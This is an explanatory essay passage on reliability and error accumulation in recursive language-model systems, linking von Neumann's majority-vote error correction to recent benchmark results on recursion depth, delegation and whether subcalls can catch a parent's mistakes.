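In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably with parts that fail at random. Aksu presents the result on checked recursion as a counterpart to this line of work.

Von Neumann's basic part has three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them carry, but it malfunctions with probability ε. Suppose each input is wrong with a probability of at most η. In general, the output can be wrong with a probability as high as ε + 3η, so errors build up from stage to stage. But if the three inputs should all carry the same message and their errors are independent, the limit is

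ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

which can be smaller than η. This suggests building the machine in triplicate and taking a majority.

If ε is below one sixth, repeating this step brings the error rate to a stable level a little above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time would give outputs that are wrong about 10% of the time. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate approaches 50%, however good the original inputs were. Von Neumann's rigorous construction, which works for any machine without feedback loops, required ε to be below 0.73%. It also roughly tripled the number of parts for each further stage of computation, and he called it impractical.

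The output of a machine with single wires also can't be more reliable than the last part, which produces it. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each message on a bundle of wires and reading the bundle as a whole. Between computing stages, a restoring stage takes majority votes among wires in the bundle. If its parts work perfectly and 20% of the wires are wrong, about 10% are wrong after one restoring stage, 3% after two and 0.3% after three. The wires have to be shuffled before each stage, because three wires that branch from the same wire share its error, so a majority vote among them can't correct it.

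Language models have an advantage over von Neumann's design because an ordinary program can count their votes almost perfectly, whereas his voters were as unreliable as every other part. But copies of a model that make a systematic error on the same prompt are like three wires that branch off from one, and shuffling can't make their errors independent. The top-level call can also fail, like the last part in von Neumann's design, by misreading replies that are all correct.

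### Recursive language models

An early use of recursion with language models was reading long texts. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise short passages of a book, then summarise the summaries until only one remained. People had designed that procedure in advance, whereas in the recursive language models that Zhang and colleagues proposed in December 2025, the model decides how to divide the text.

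The software stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. At first, the top-level model receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, split it into pieces and call a model on each piece, often in a loop. The code stores the replies in more variables, and the top-level model receives only a shortened version of what the code prints. In the experiments with GPT-5, the subcalls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the model wasn't strictly calling copies of itself.

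One of the tests was OOLONG, which had 50 tasks of about 131,000 tokens each. The model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list of questions and then combine the results, for example by counting. GPT-5 alone scored 44.0, and the first version of the paper reported 56.5 with recursion, a gain of about six tasks out of 50.

A revised version tests several recursion depths. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls get their own Python sessions. The other tests in the table are OOLONG-Pairs, with 20 questions about pairs of entries; BrowseComp-Plus, with 150 questions about collections of 1,000 documents; and CodeQA, with questions about large code repositories.

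| Model and maximum depth | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 43.5 | 17.3 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
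| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 44.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 32.0 | 21.1 | 68.7 | 44.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from handling the text through code. The BrowseComp-Plus documents don't fit in GPT-5's context, so GPT-5 alone scored zero, but it scored 88.0 with code and no subcalls. OOLONG is the best evidence for subcalls, because code alone lowered GPT-5's score there and adding subcalls raised it by 20 points. Without subcalls, a model has to classify entries by searching for keywords.

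The effect of allowing deeper recursion depends on the model and the test. GPT-5 gained 18 points on OOLONG-Pairs between depths 1 and 3, but its gain on OOLONG was a single task. Qwen3-Coder lost 22 points on OOLONG at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to syntax errors, which were common in Qwen3-Coder's code. Deeper recursion passes these errors on to subcalls that also have to write code. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus. Its average over the four tests fell only slightly, from 43 at depth 1 to 41 at depth 3. The depth setting is also only a limit, so a model allowed three levels may use fewer.

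### Tests of deeper recursion

There is a theoretical reason to want more depth. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that recursion to a fixed depth can solve no more problems than a single context that the model keeps short by summarising its earlier text. With unlimited depth, the length of a computation can grow exponentially with the size of the context. But the proof assumes a model that makes no mistakes, and the required depth may also grow exponentially. By the formula for unchecked trees, even a tiny error rate would ruin such a computation.

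*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the original experiments in March 2026 with two other models and added a second level of recursion. The two tests were OOLONG and finding a particular phrase in a long text.

| Test and model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Phrase search, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
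| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Depth 2 did worse than depth 1 in three of the four comparisons and equally well in the fourth. But Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions. The largest drop between the two depths, from 85% to 70%, is a difference of only three questions, which could easily be chance. The fall from 20 correct answers without recursion to 14 at depth 2 is harder to attribute to chance.

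Many of the failures were also formatting errors. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. DeepSeek scored 0% on OOLONG because it wrote long explanations where the test required a short fixed form, even though it had found the answers. Its rise to 42.1% is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning.

In a different kind of failure at depth 2, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" in a text and answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because they make atomic nuclei unusually stable. It had evidently answered from memory instead of from the text. In another run it spent 12 minutes rechecking results it already had. The average time for a phrase search rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2.

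Recursion can also lower accuracy on tasks that a model handles well in one call. *DAR* (2026) tested models on applying written rules to cases. With a recursive set-up, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on a test called Airline and from 69.2% to 11.4% on tax-law questions with numerical answers. On yes/no questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy hardly changed, and Qwen3-Coder's rose from 59.1% to 69.7%. The limits of 10 rounds and 50 subcalls may have contributed to the drops. Like Wang's results, these suggest that splitting a problem that already fits in one context adds handovers without giving the model access to new information.

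Training may matter more than recursion depth. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model to decide when to delegate, how to word a subtask and how to combine the replies. It reports positive results beyond depth 1 and contrasts them with Wang's. Zhang and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B's recursive performance by a median of 28% by training it on only 1,000 example runs from unrelated tasks.

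Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve logical formulas by recursive search. Each call fixes the value of one variable and hands the simplified formula to a new call. If the new call returns no solution, the parent call tries the opposite value. The model correctly determined whether a solution existed for 98% of easy formulas and 95% of medium ones. It scored 64% on hard formulas, which it hadn't trained on, and many of its longer searches went wrong. Guessing would score 50%, and the larger models in the comparison, which had no such training, were all close to that on the hard set.

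Coding tools already let models delegate. *Spine* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex can start child sessions and that Claude Code can call subagents. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each subagent has the same tools as its parent and can start subagents of its own, by default to a depth of three. Subagents of the same parent can't communicate with each other. This keeps them from copying each other's mistakes, but it also means only the parent can notice when their answers conflict.

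### Whether a subcall can correct an error

Yang and colleagues respond to the worry that errors accumulate in recursion. They argue that a single chain of thought of the same total length could spread a mistake just as well, and that recursion has an advantage because a subcall's working disappears when it returns. A false step in that working can't mislead the parent or any other subcall. This is a fair reply, but it covers only the working, and a wrong answer still goes to the parent.

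Their experiment with the board game Go supports the claim about working. They trained small models to decide which player could force a win on a 4 × 4 board. A model that wrote one long chain named the right winner 96.9% of the time, but its search was a valid proof only 81.6% of the time. The recursive model's figures were 99.2% and 96.9%, respectively.

Isolating subproblems can also stop a model from learning shortcuts that fail on longer problems. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either in one long text or with a separate context for each subproblem. Both were almost perfect on calculations of familiar length. On calculations 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the network with separate contexts scored 99.3% and the one using a single long text scored 24.5%. The second network could learn shortcuts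 from the long text, such as copying a number that happened to match the answer during training. In this task, though, each subproblem contained everything needed to solve it.

The strongest reason to expect a subcall to correct errors is that its fresh context contains no earlier answer for the model to stay consistent with. When researchers presented GPT-4 with its own false claims in a new session, it rejected most of them. In a recursive scheme, however, the parent model, rather than a researcher, chooses the question, so its mistake can enter the new context as part of that question.

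In the pencil problem, suppose the parent has written 398 for 17 × 24. If it sends a subcall only the subtraction 398 − 35, the correct reply is 363, and the error survives. If it sends the question of whether 17 × 24 is 398, the subcall can detect the error. If it sends the original problem, the subcall can reach 373 without seeing the 398, and the mismatch with the parent's result can expose the error. But little would prompt the parent to make either of these last two calls unless it had already detected a possible error. A system that relies on subcalls for correction therefore needs software or training that makes the parent run such checks.

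A parent agent can also fail to pass on part of the question. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), some agents had to copy their instructions into each message to a subagent. The user's instruction to search lecture notes for certain answers got lost along the way, and the agents didn't search in any run. In the paper's own system, an agent can pass on the complete history as a variable. One run of this system answered correctly after 65 handovers, at a depth of 66. Each agent in that run continued the previous one's work, so the result doesn't test a branching tree. Passing on the full history also loses some of the benefit of a fresh context, because the new agent has access to old mistakes.

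A model that words its subtasks well can still choose the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of connected parts. With recursion, its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score reached 65.6% and the mathematics score 32.0%. The same model did the work in both cases, so much of the loss must have come from how it split the problems. In the extreme case, an agent passes on its whole task unchanged, and the next agent does the same. *LCM* (2026) prevents this by requiring each agent to pass on less than its full task. This rule guarantees that the recursion ends, but the agent can still divide the task badly.

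A subcall to the same model is subject to the same systematic errors. Changing the question can sometimes avoid them. For example, GPT-5.2 got a hard step in Checkers Jumping right by starting two moves earlier.

Finally, the parent has to judge the reply. Suppose the parent and the subcall each answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong answer. Both are right 81% of the time, and exactly one is right 18% of the time. If the parent picks the right answer in a share *j* of the cases where only one is right, its accuracy is 81% + 18% × *j*. A parent that always keeps its own answer or picks at random stays at 90%. At *j* = 80%, accuracy rises to 95.4%. If half of each one's errors are shared and the rest are independent, accuracy at the same *j* is only 92.8%.

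*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tries to improve this judgement. Before a subcall begins, the parent writes a short list of weighted criteria for success, so it can't adjust them afterwards to suit the reply. The system then scores several candidate replies and passes the best one up. This guards against a persuasive but poor reply, but offers less protection if the parent has misunderstood the task, because the criteria will contain the same misunderstanding.

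When a subcall's reply is easy to test, a program can check it instead of the model. For example, software can test a proposed solution to a logical formula and reject a wrong one with near certainty. If the subcall returns that no solution exists, there is usually no quick test, and a wrong reply can make the parent abandon the correct branch of the search.
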